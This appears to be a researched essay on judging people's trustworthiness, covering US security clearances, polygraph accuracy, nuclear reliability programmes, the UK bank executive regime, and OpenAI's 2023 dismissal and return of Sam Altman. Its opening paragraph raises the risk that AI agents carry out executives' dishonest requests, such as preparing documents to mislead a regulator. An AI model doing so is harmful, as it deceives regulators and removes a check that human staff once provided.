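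For an executive at an AI company, the more serious problem may be that fewer people are in a position to refuse dishonest requests. An executive who wants to mislead a regulator has usually needed staff to prepare the documents, and any of them could object or report it. AI agents can now do much of that work, and the executive has authority over how the company trains them. An interview about past lies may not reveal this risk, since people can ask for a result without realizing they are asking for a lie. The instructions that executives and engineers give to AI agents would be better evidence, if the company keeps them where the person being assessed can't edit them.

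## How vetting works in government, nuclear facilities and finance

Governments and financial regulators vet people without a well-validated test of trustworthiness. They collect information from questionnaires, interviews, references and records, and then an official makes a judgement. The United States vets several million people this way for access to classified information. Nuclear facilities add medical checks and rules against working alone, and UK regulators must approve the people who run banks. These systems have had some well-known failures, but it is much harder to establish how often they succeed.

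### How the United States grants a clearance

An applicant for a US security clearance first fills in a form long known as the SF-86. The Moynihan Commission, which reviewed government secrecy in the 1990s, describes it as a personal history statement covering past homes, education, jobs, relatives and criminal history. The form also asks about foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and lying on it deliberately is a crime. Investigators check the answers against police, court and credit records. For the higher clearances, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, including some the applicant didn't name.

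An official called an adjudicator then decides. Since June 2017, federal agencies have used the same criteria, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. Three of its 13 guidelines concern allegiance and foreign ties. The others cover sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computer systems. Each guideline lists facts that may count against an applicant and facts that may offset them. For example, a brother in a foreign country may count against an applicant if a government there could put pressure on him, but much less if the applicant is unlikely to have to choose between the brother's interests and those of the United States.

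Under SEAD 4, adjudicators weigh everything they know about a person, favourable and unfavourable, without a set pass mark. Among other things, they consider how serious and recent any misconduct was, how old the person was at the time and whether it is likely to happen again. *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), a factsheet from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, describes the aim as deciding whether someone is an acceptable security risk, which is more modest than certifying good character. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant, so some trustworthy people are refused by design. Agencies normally give people they refuse the reasons and a chance to appeal.

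SEAD 4 states that there is no positive test for allegiance, only negative indicators. It also says that the process depends on applicants supplying relevant information about themselves, and it treats deliberate falsification as a serious concern in its own right. An applicant who admits to past drug use may therefore do better than one who hides it and gets caught, but this gives applicants a reason to be honest only if investigators catch a reasonable share of lies.

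SEAD 4 doesn't cover the most powerful officials: the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and federal judges whom the President appointed. Voters or the Senate judge their fitness instead. The chief executive of a company with classified contracts does normally need a clearance, but adjudicators assess whether the executive would protect government secrets, not whether they would use the company's power responsibly.

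To see a classified document, a person is supposed to need both a clearance and a work reason to see it. The Moynihan Commission found that agencies seldom applied the second requirement strictly, except in some special programmes that kept lists of who had access. When agencies apply it loosely, security depends more on vetting than the system's designers intended.

People have questioned the evidence behind the guidelines for decades. In 1985, when 11 Americans were arrested for espionage, a Pentagon commission under General Richard Stilwell asked for research showing that the grounds for refusing a clearance, such as heavy drinking, are linked to the loss of secrets. The Pentagon responded by founding a research centre, PERSEREC, which built a database of American spies. Fischer's *Espionage* describes its first analysis, of 117 spies, 39 of whom were known to have abused drugs or alcohol.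 Fischer gives no figure for colleagues with the same access who didn't spy, so we can't tell whether that share is unusually high. Spies caught before they had passed anything on were more likely than the others to be substance abusers, so drinking may be a better sign of an incompetent spy than of a dangerous one.

### Continuous vetting

US agencies used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances about every ten. Britain still uses similar intervals. *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the standard UK clearance can run for ten years without a formal review and the highest level for seven, and that backlogs often extend both periods.

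The United States has largely replaced these reviews with continuous vetting, in which computers repeatedly search criminal, financial and public records on people who already have access. When a search finds something, such as an arrest, an analyst confirms that the record belongs to the right person and decides whether it matters. An investigator may then look into it, and an adjudicator applies SEAD 4 again, considering whether the person reported the problem voluntarily, told the truth about it and got help. The Defense Department had enrolled all its cleared staff and contractors in continuous vetting by late 2021.

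Under a ten-year cycle, an arrest one year after a review could go unnoticed for nine years. But finding arrests and debts sooner prevents betrayals only if people who are about to betray their employer tend to have them. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a later analysis of the PERSEREC database, Herbig (2017) found that 68% of those who started spying after 1989 received no payment, so a financial check would have found no income from spying.

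Automated checks also reveal little about private relationships. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor with a top secret clearance, began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, and he reported her but changed her name to a man's.

In RUSI's commentary, the insider-risk specialist Paul Martin says colleagues and managers are often the best or only detectors of such risks, since much of what people do at work leaves no digital trace. He also criticises some guides to personnel security for listing many warning signs based on little more than guesswork. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, by Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) of a US national laboratory, reviews software that scores people's records or looks for unusual behaviour. So few insider cases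 are known that developers have to test this software on substitute measures, and good results on those may not carry over to real insiders. Baweja and colleagues recommend using such systems only to support human decisions.

### When the intent to betray arose

A check before hiring can't detect an intention that someone hasn't formed yet. Herbig's data on 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offenses show how many had already passed a check when they began.

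| Clearance when espionage began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held a clearance | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Held none | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Unknown | 5 | 3 | 1 |

About two-thirds (138 of the 209) held a clearance when they started. Of the 62 who didn't, 21 had an accomplice with access and 10 relied on their memory of classified information from earlier work. The share without a clearance rose over time, but this doesn't show that vetting improved, because the authorities now treat a wider range of offences as espionage, including export-control breaches by people who never needed a clearance.

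The spies have also been starting later in life. Just over half of those who began spying after 1989 were at least 40, so an assessment at the start of their working lives would have had to predict their conduct decades later.

Interviews with spies suggest that few planned their betrayal before they were hired. In a government study called Project Slammer, psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed about 30 imprisoned spies for several hours each. According to Fischer, none had entered a position of trust intending to commit espionage. Most were manipulative and dominant, while a smaller group were passive, easily influenced and low in self-esteem. It would be hard to identify both groups with a single personality test because their traits are nearly opposite.

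A 2013 British study reached a similar conclusion from a broader set of cases. The UK's security agency for national infrastructure, then called CPNI, analysed insider acts from Britain and abroad to find out how and why they happened (*Reducing Insider Risk*). According to its successor, NPSA, the insider acted on their own initiative after seeing an opportunity at work in 76% of the cases, and only 6% were deliberate infiltrations. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article for British police, makes the same point about officers such as David Carrick, a serial rapist. It argues that screening before employment is limited because most incidents happen after hiring, and some happen outside work.

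These studies probably underestimate infiltration. An imprisoned spy who had planned everything in advance might refuse to be interviewed, or might describe the crime as a lapse. Infiltrators may also be harder to catch. In the PERSEREC analysis that Fischer describes, the authorities caught 44% of volunteer spies before they did any damage, but only 7% of recruited spies.

Some infiltrators have succeeded. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez while she was a graduate student, and she then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. In 1985 the two travelled to Cuba on false passports for training that included practice polygraph tests. Montes became the top intelligence official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied there until her arrest in 2001. She passed a polygraph test during that time. Cuban intelligence also told another recruit, Kendall Myers, to look for a job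 that would give him access to secrets. He became an analyst at the State Department, and he and his wife spied for about 30 years.

Vetting does sometimes stop such people. Glenn Shriver, an American who had taken about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers, applied to join the CIA's clandestine service and concealed those contacts on his forms. The FBI arrested him in 2010, before the CIA had hired him. The public record doesn't show how much the routine checks contributed.

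If most betrayers decide to betray only after they are hired, checks on people who already have access deserve at least as much effort as checks on applicants. But there may still be something to find in an applicant who joins honestly, such as a tendency to react badly to debt or a lost promotion.

Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money after a divorce. The Soviets executed at least ten of the sources he betrayed. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The warning signs included his heavy drinking and a house he bought for $540,000 in cash on a government salary. A colleague reported his spending in 1989, but the inquiry moved slowly, and investigators accepted for a time that the money came from his wife's family. The FBI arrested him in 1994. The case is a fairly good argument for following up colleagues'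 reports rather than adding polygraph tests.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In a common version, the examiner mixes relevant questions, which are about the matter under investigation, with comparison questions, such as whether the person has ever lied to someone who trusted them. In theory, a liar reacts more strongly to the relevant questions and a truthful person to the comparison questions. For each pair of questions and each type of signal, the examiner scores the difference from −3 to +3, where a negative score means a stronger reaction to the relevant question. If the scores add up to −6 or lower, the result typically counts as deception, +6 or higher as truthfulness, and anything in between as inconclusive.

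An innocent person who finds an accusation frightening may also react more strongly to the relevant questions. When police ask about a particular theft, it is at least clear what would count as a lie. The National Research Council explained that screening has no specific event to ask about, so the questions are generic, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An engineer who once said slightly too much at a conference might not know whether "no" is a lie, and the examiner might not know either.

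The review measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. In 52 sets of laboratory results, the National Research Council found typical values between 0.81 and 0.91, which is much better than chance and better than any interviewer does by watching someone's face. But the experiments mostly concerned specific events, such as a mock theft, and the participants had no training in how to beat the tests.

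The council then worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an index of 0.90, which it considered too generous for screening.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Other employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Other employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

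With the first threshold, the agency would have to investigate about 1,600 people to find eight spies. With the second, the investigation would be manageable, but eight of the ten spies would pass the test and keep their jobs. The council concluded that the polygraph is not accurate enough to rely on in security screening. The chairman of its committee called the polygraph a "blunt instrument", according to Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector*. The Department of Energy, which had commissioned the review, later narrowed its use of the test.

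Defenders of the polygraph reply that its value comes partly from deterrence and confessions, not only from accurate readings of the charts. A person who expects a test may decide not to sell secrets, or not to apply for the job, and people confess during the examination to things that no record check would have found. The council accepted that both effects can occur, and admissions certainly do. But it had no good evidence on how many people the test deters, and both effects depend on people believing that the test works. That belief will be strongest in nervous, inexperienced people and weakest in someone like Montes, whose handlers had let her practise.

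Another defence of the polygraph is that doctors also routinely use imperfect tests. *A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic Tools* (2003), originally a report for the Defense Department's own polygraph institute, compared the polygraph with medical and psychological tests. The comparison is fair on accuracy, but a doctor can usually follow a suspicious scan with a more reliable test, such as a biopsy, while a security officer has no similar test for disloyalty.

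SEAD 4 bars agencies from refusing or removing a clearance because an examiner judged the polygraph charts to show deception, unless they have other significant information. In practice, this makes the polygraph a way of getting people to talk, so it can penalise people for being candid, as overt integrity tests do.

### Reliability programmes at nuclear and biological facilities

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan (2014), applies lessons from past failures to nuclear security. Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that background checks will solve the insider problem. They point out that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other thefts, nobody noticed that the material was missing, which also suggests insiders.

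The US Department of Energy uses the SEAD 4 guidelines to decide who may have access to special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. For the most sensitive jobs, it adds the Human Reliability Program. Each year a supervisor reviews the person's conduct, and a doctor and a psychologist examine them. A manager and a security official then look at the results together. Staff also take random drug and alcohol tests. They must report their own medical problems and medicines, and any worrying behaviour by colleagues.

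A clearance assesses how likely a person is to betray a trust in the coming years, while a reliability programme checks whether they are fit to do a dangerous job now. Exhaustion, grief or a new medicine can be enough to take someone off duty. Such conditions are far more common than treason and easier to observe, so the programme can be useful even if it doesn't identify potential traitors.

Because these conditions aren't anyone's fault, the programme separates removal from blame. A supervisor who has a concern can take someone off sensitive duties immediately. The department's rules treat this as a precaution, not a finding that the person is unfit, and removal alone isn't a reason to cut their pay or benefits. This makes it easier for supervisors to act on weak evidence. It should also make staff more willing to report a struggling colleague, or themselves, although some will still hide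 a problem to protect their careers.

Removal is quite common. From the mid-1970s to the end of the 1980s, the armed forces removed roughly 3% to 5% of participants a year from the Personnel Reliability Program, the Defense Department's equivalent for nuclear weapons. Alcohol, drugs and poor discipline accounted for many of these removals. Nobody knows how many of the people removed would have caused an accident or done deliberate harm.

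Peer reporting is the weak point. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes an experiment in which researchers sent employees three increasingly blatant mock recruitment messages, based on real ones from foreign adversaries. No more than 39% of employees reported them. Reporting a friend who has started drinking is much harder than reporting a stranger's message, so the reporting rate for colleagues may well be lower.

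The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain materials, and each of the two must know enough about the work to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. A thief therefore needs an accomplice or a distracted partner. Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that insiders never conspire, or that staff follow security rules just because they exist. Two tired people who trust each other may start taking turns instead of watching each other. Even so, the rule doesn't depend on judging character, so it works against insiders no test would have identified, including those who decided to act only that morning.

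### Bruce Ivins and the warning signs that nobody used

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory for decades. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Some scientists still doubt his guilt, and a separate scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

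After Ivins died, a court gave a panel of psychiatrists and other experts access to his medical records. The panel reported in 2011 that he had a long history of obsession and revenge. He had broken into the houses of a sorority he resented and had stalked and harassed women connected with it. In 2000 he told a counsellor that he had planned to poison a young woman he knew. He had also written to a colleague about his paranoid thoughts.

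The panel concluded that this history should have kept Ivins away from anthrax and that the Army could have found much of it. He had given officials permission to see his medical records and had disclosed on forms that he was receiving psychiatric treatment, but nobody followed up properly. His counsellor, his colleagues and the Army each had part of the information, and no one had the job of putting it together.

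Panels like this judge with hindsight. The experts started from the FBI's conclusion and didn't examine other scientists with troubled histories who never harmed anyone. Many researchers have had psychiatric treatment, and a laboratory that treats it as a warning sign will discourage its staff from seeking it. SEAD 4 is meant to prevent this by forbidding any negative inference based solely on mental health counselling. In Ivins's case the important facts were the break-ins and the plan to poison someone, and an investigator could have pursued those by asking about past conduct, without objecting to psychiatric treatment.

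Ivins had also worked alone in the anthrax laboratory on several nights shortly before the letters were sent. Under a rule requiring two people in the laboratory, a colleague could have noticed unexplained work without knowing anything about his mental health. If the FBI's account is right, that rule would have addressed the danger more directly than a better psychological assessment.

US laboratories now face stricter rules. Anyone with access to the most dangerous germs and toxins must pass an FBI records check, and since 2012 laboratories holding the highest-risk ones have had to assess people's suitability before giving them access and monitor it afterwards. But in 2009 the government's biosecurity advisory board had recommended against a national reliability programme on the nuclear model. It saw too little evidence that such programmes identify people who will misuse germs, and worried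 that they would drive good scientists out of the field.

### How UK regulators vet bank executives

Clearances and reliability programmes are designed for insiders, but the closest existing model for vetting executives is the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. A bank can't appoint a chief executive, chair, finance director or head of risk until a regulator approves that person. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is responsible for the soundness of banks and insurers, shares this work with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which is responsible for how firms treat customers and markets.

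The firm must first satisfy itself that the candidate is "fit and proper", a test covering honesty, integrity, reputation, competence and financial soundness. It checks criminal records and asks for references from everyone who employed the candidate in the past six years. It then sends the regulator an application with a statement of what the candidate will be personally responsible for. The regulators search their own records, consult regulators abroad if necessary, and interview candidates for the most important jobs. They normally have three months to decide. They can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions or a time limit. The firm and the candidate can challenge a refusal before an independent tribunal.

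Assessors judge honesty mostly by past conduct. In its rules, the FCA tells assessors to consider convictions, findings by other regulators, dismissals and requests to resign from positions of trust, and whether the person has been candid with regulators before. The regulators don't require a personality test or try to measure a candidate's motives.

The rules on references deal with several of the problems that let American schools pass dangerous teachers on to other schools. A former employer in the regime must respond to a reference request, disclose proven breaches of the conduct rules, and correct the reference if it later discovers serious misconduct. It may not sign an agreement that limits what it can disclose. These duties bind only regulated firms, so they don't help with a candidate who comes from a technology company or from abroad.

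After approval, firms must reassess their senior managers at least once a year and report serious concerns. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulators can act against that manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. They can also ban people from the industry. Anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a bank also needs approval, and reputation is one of the criteria. A founder who controls a bank through shares can therefore be assessed without applying for a job there.

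Formal refusals are rare, and regulators approve well over nine in ten applications. When they have doubts, they usually tell the firm, which then withdraws the application. A withdrawal spares the candidate a public finding but makes the regime hard to evaluate, because published totals don't separate candidates whose honesty was in doubt from those who lacked experience or took another job. Some unsuitable people also never apply because they expect to fail, and others drop out when the firm runs its own checks.

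In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards found that the system this regime replaced had mainly checked people before they took a job, with little control over what they did afterwards. It also found that senior bankers had largely escaped personal responsibility for the failures of the financial crisis. Under that system, the regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. He left in 2013, shortly before the size of the bank's losses and then his drug use became public. The FCA banned him from the industry in 2018.

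The PRA evaluated the new regime in 2020, and the great majority of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. This is only mildly encouraging, because firms have little reason to tell their regulator otherwise. The evaluation didn't measure whether approved executives behaved more honestly than they would have without the regime. Any improvement may also owe more to clearer responsibilities than to the assessment of character.

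Jes Staley's career shows what the regime can do about a sitting chief executive. He took over at Barclays in December 2015, approved under the old system. In 2016 he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising one of his hires, although the bank was treating the author as a whistleblower. The regulators fined him about £640,000 in 2018 but didn't find him unfit, and he kept his job. In 2019 Barclays sent the FCA a letter, approved by Staley, saying that he had no close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Emails from his previous employer, JPMorgan, showed otherwise. The FCA decided to ban him in 2023, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.

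No assessment before Staley's appointment could have covered a letter written four years later. The regulators succeeded against him because they had a dated statement, another company's emails and the legal power to demand an explanation. They were also independent of Barclays, whose board had continued to support him after the first case. But the tribunal's decision came about six years after the letter, and Staley had already left the bank in 2021.

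### The missing evidence about people who were refused

In all of these systems, officials learn about some of their wrong approvals, usually after a scandal, but almost never about their wrong refusals. Someone refused a security clearance or a job running a bank never gets the chance to show how they would have used it. This encourages officials to become stricter after every failure, whether or not the extra refusals prevent anything.

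Millions of Americans have held clearances, and Herbig's database contains 138 people who held one when they began to spy. That small number doesn't show whether vetting works. Perhaps vetting kept out most other would-be spies, or perhaps very few people would betray their country even without it. To tell which, researchers would need a group of people with similar access and no vetting, and no government is going to create one. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of work at PERSEREC and elsewhere, reports progress in understanding some kinds of insider threat but also significant remaining gaps.

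Agencies could still learn more from data they already have. SEAD 4 allows adjudicators to approve some people who fail the normal standards, if the risk seems manageable, and requires agencies to record these exceptions. Researchers could compare these people's later security violations with those of people who met the standards. Adjudicators presumably grant exceptions to the safest of those who fail, so this comparison would understate how useful the standards are.

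Differences between adjudicators could also be used to test whether vetting works, much as Honigsberg and Jacob used differences between arbitrators. If agencies assign cases more or less at random, and people cleared by lenient adjudicators later commit more violations than people cleared by strict ones, then the strict adjudicators' extra refusals prevented some violations. The test would have to use fairly common offences, such as mishandling documents or lying about foreign contacts, because even a system with millions of members has too few spies to compare.

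## What the record of AI companies shows about judging their own people

Vetting agencies seldom find out whether they judged someone correctly. AI companies know even less about their own judgements, because they have been making them for only a few years, and they publish almost nothing about them. But since 2023 a failed dismissal, a lawsuit and a criminal case have revealed a good deal about how people at OpenAI judged their colleagues.

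Cases like these can show how a judgement of character goes wrong, or why people who know about a problem don't act, but not how common dishonesty is at AI companies. OpenAI appears so often partly because a lawsuit made its staff's private messages public, and nobody has searched its competitors' files as thoroughly.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work, but it gave no examples, Fortune (2023) reported. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion, announced that both men would lead a new research team there, and about 700 employees threatened to leave, according to an earlier Fortune report (2023). Altman returned within days. Of the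 directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Two sets of documents record colleagues' doubts about Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote memos for the board in 2023. Dario Amodei had made notes about his time at OpenAI, which he left to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, writing in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, described both sets as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with such an important technology.

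Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had found no single decisive piece of evidence. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a table tennis champion, which he says was probably a joke. Others made more serious allegations, that he had concealed some of his financial interests and had deceived directors and executives about the safety tests a product needed. Altman has testified that he disclosed his conflicts of interest and stepped back from decisions where appropriate. He also said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

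The investigation also shows that a claim can spread widely without being true. Officials, investors and rivals told Farrow lurid stories about Altman's private life, often as common knowledge. After months of checking, he and Marantz found no evidence for the most persistent of them, and found that Altman's rivals were promoting it. A board that judged claims by how many people repeated them would have been misled. The reporters were evidently willing to reject accusations against Altman, which is some reason to take seriously the ones they kept.

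### Sutskever's memo under questioning

Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, which makes his evidence easier to assess. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his memo on Altman was 52 pages long, and he began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever wrote it after the independent directors asked him for screenshots, a request that most likely came from D'Angelo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

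Much of the memo was second-hand. It included a claim about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, which Sutskever had heard from Murati. She had heard it from another executive, and Sutskever didn't check it with that executive. Sutskever also accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on the safety review of a new model, but never asked the colleague. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although he had learned no facts that changed his view of that episode.

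Counting sources without tracing them can make a case look much stronger than it is. Take an invented executive with a 10% chance of being seriously dishonest, and suppose that a colleague is three times as likely to report a lie if the executive is dishonest as if they are honest. One report raises the chance to 25%. Four independent reports raise it to 90%, but if all four repeat one person's account, it stays at 25%. (These figures illustrate the arithmetic and estimate nothing about Altman.)

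Some of Sutskever's evidence was first-hand. He testified that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. If Sutskever remembers correctly, this is direct evidence that Altman made incompatible statements, but weaker evidence that he lied, because Altman could have changed his mind or each man could have heard what he hoped to hear.

The memo also named people for the directors to talk to, but Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had followed up. He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had sent the memo by a form of disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

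That fear explains why the directors might have wanted to gather evidence before they confronted Altman, but not why they dismissed him without hearing his answer. They could have secured copies of the relevant messages, asked him for his account of each episode and only then shown him the evidence, as in the interview technique that Hartwig and her colleagues tested on police trainees.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. A board assessing a witness like this should ask what he believed before he started collecting evidence, because people who have already reached a verdict tend to notice whatever supports it. But waiting also made sense for anyone who expected a friendly board to side with the chief executive.

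### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the work, according to OpenAI (2023). WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. In its March 2024 summary of the findings, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. According to the summary, the board had acted within its powers but hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and his conduct "did not mandate removal".

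Both sides can find support in this summary. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, so the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he hadn't been candid. But the summary includes no finding on whether he had been. The finding that his conduct did not require dismissal is also much weaker than a finding that he told the truth.

The summary also ruled out concerns about product safety as a reason for the dismissal, although Sutskever's memo included an accusation about a safety review. A director can think a model is safe enough to release and still object to being misled about how the company checked it. But a reader who learns only that safety wasn't the issue may wrongly infer that nobody had complained of dishonesty about safety.

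The review had far more evidence than the old board, but its independence can be doubted. Altman later testified that a key condition for his return was a new board that "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The directors who oversaw the review therefore owed their seats to an agreement he had helped shape. However, Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, and D'Angelo was still a director when the board declared its full confidence in Altman.

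OpenAI published only the summary of the investigation report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders can't check which episodes WilmerHale examined, or whether it believed Altman or his accusers about each one. By contrast, when Britain's financial regulator banned Jes Staley, an independent tribunal reviewed the decision and published its reasons.

### What sworn testimony added

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing AI business, sued the company, claiming it had betrayed its charitable purpose. Among other things, he wanted Altman removed. Several of Altman's former colleagues testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026.

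Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, testified that no single event was the cause. She described a "pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Murati complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. She said that he had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her testimony is especially useful because she had supplied most of the material for Sutskever's memo, and lawyers could question her directly.

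Altman disagreed with these accounts. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I think so." He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The lawyer also challenged his 2023 statement to the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, because he hadn't mentioned an indirect interest through another company. A statement like that is a good subject for an assessment because assessors can compare the transcript with a financial record. But whether it was dishonest depends on what he thought the senators were asking.

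The trial also produced a 2017 document in which Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they didn't trust his judgements in negotiations over OpenAI's structure. They also asked whether building advanced AI was really his main motive. Both men kept working with him for another six years. Despite their shared doubts, they disagreed about Altman's dismissal in 2023. Sutskever argued for it, and Brockman resigned in protest against it.

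Sutskever and Murati, who both testified, have each founded an AI company, so they might benefit from damage to OpenAI. But Sutskever testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that its value had risen since he left, and that it was probably paying his legal fees. He stands to lose money if he harms the company, which makes rivalry a less convincing explanation for his testimony.

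After about two hours, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. It did not rule on their merits (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict settled none of this. Even a ruling on the merits would have been about OpenAI's obligations as a charity, with Altman's honesty as one part of the evidence.

### Why close observers reached opposite verdicts

People who had worked closely with Altman disagreed more about how to respond to his conduct than about the conduct itself. Murati considered him deceptive at times but wanted him to stay as chief executive. She pressed the board to justify the dismissal more fully and feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Sutskever had thought dismissal appropriate, but within days he signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted to save the company. A signature on that letter was therefore poor evidence that the signer trusted Altman.

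Employees also had different opportunities to notice a problem. If an executive tells two people different things, each account may seem clear and sincere, and only someone who compares them will see the contradiction. Most of the 700 employees who supported Altman probably had few private conversations with him and no access to the directors' evidence, and the board had told them almost nothing. Sutskever hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal.

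Close colleagues can interpret the same contradiction differently. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he had long been a people pleaser and that he had changed over time. Farrow found people-pleasing a more plausible explanation than calculated manipulation. Some critics use clinical terms for Altman, but the evidence here couldn't support a diagnosis. Whether he was dishonest depends on whether he meant to mislead. Someone who agrees with whoever is in the room may not have a settled view to misrepresent, but a board still can't rely on what that person tells it.

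Finally, observers applied different standards. Farrow described an unsettled argument in 2023 about whether the leaders of AI companies need more integrity than other executives. A director who thinks they do may want to remove a leader for a pattern of small deceptions that most corporate boards would tolerate. Sutskever came to doubt that a higher standard was realistic. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of human-level AI will most likely be skilled with power, and that the choice will be like choosing between politicians.

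The dismissal failed mainly because the board couldn't enforce it. A better investigation would have given the directors findings to show employees and investors, but the staff and the company's largest backer could still have left with the man the board had dismissed. An assessment of a sitting executive is of little use to a board that can't act on a bad result without seriously harming the company.

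### Public promises as a track record

A company's public promises are better documented than private conversations because they have dates and fixed wording. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They searched material the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that each company had met each indicator.

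The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. Across 16 companies, that average amounts to about 8 passes out of 48, and 11 companies passed none of the three indicators.

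Wang and colleagues scored every company against the same list of promises, so neither critics nor supporters could choose which ones to count. But a zero means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. Except for one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it monitors its staff. The scores therefore partly measure openness. They also depend on the companies' own accounts, since the researchers excluded leaks and press reports.

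The scores are even weaker evidence about executives for several reasons. Some of the commitments were vague, and some hardly applied to companies that don't develop their own models. Many covered things that a company might have done anyway, such as safety research. The study also didn't measure how much a company had to give up to keep each promise, and it scored companies rather than individual executives.

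### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023. It would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up with what the models could do. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic openly explained the change, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also thought a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards without government help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

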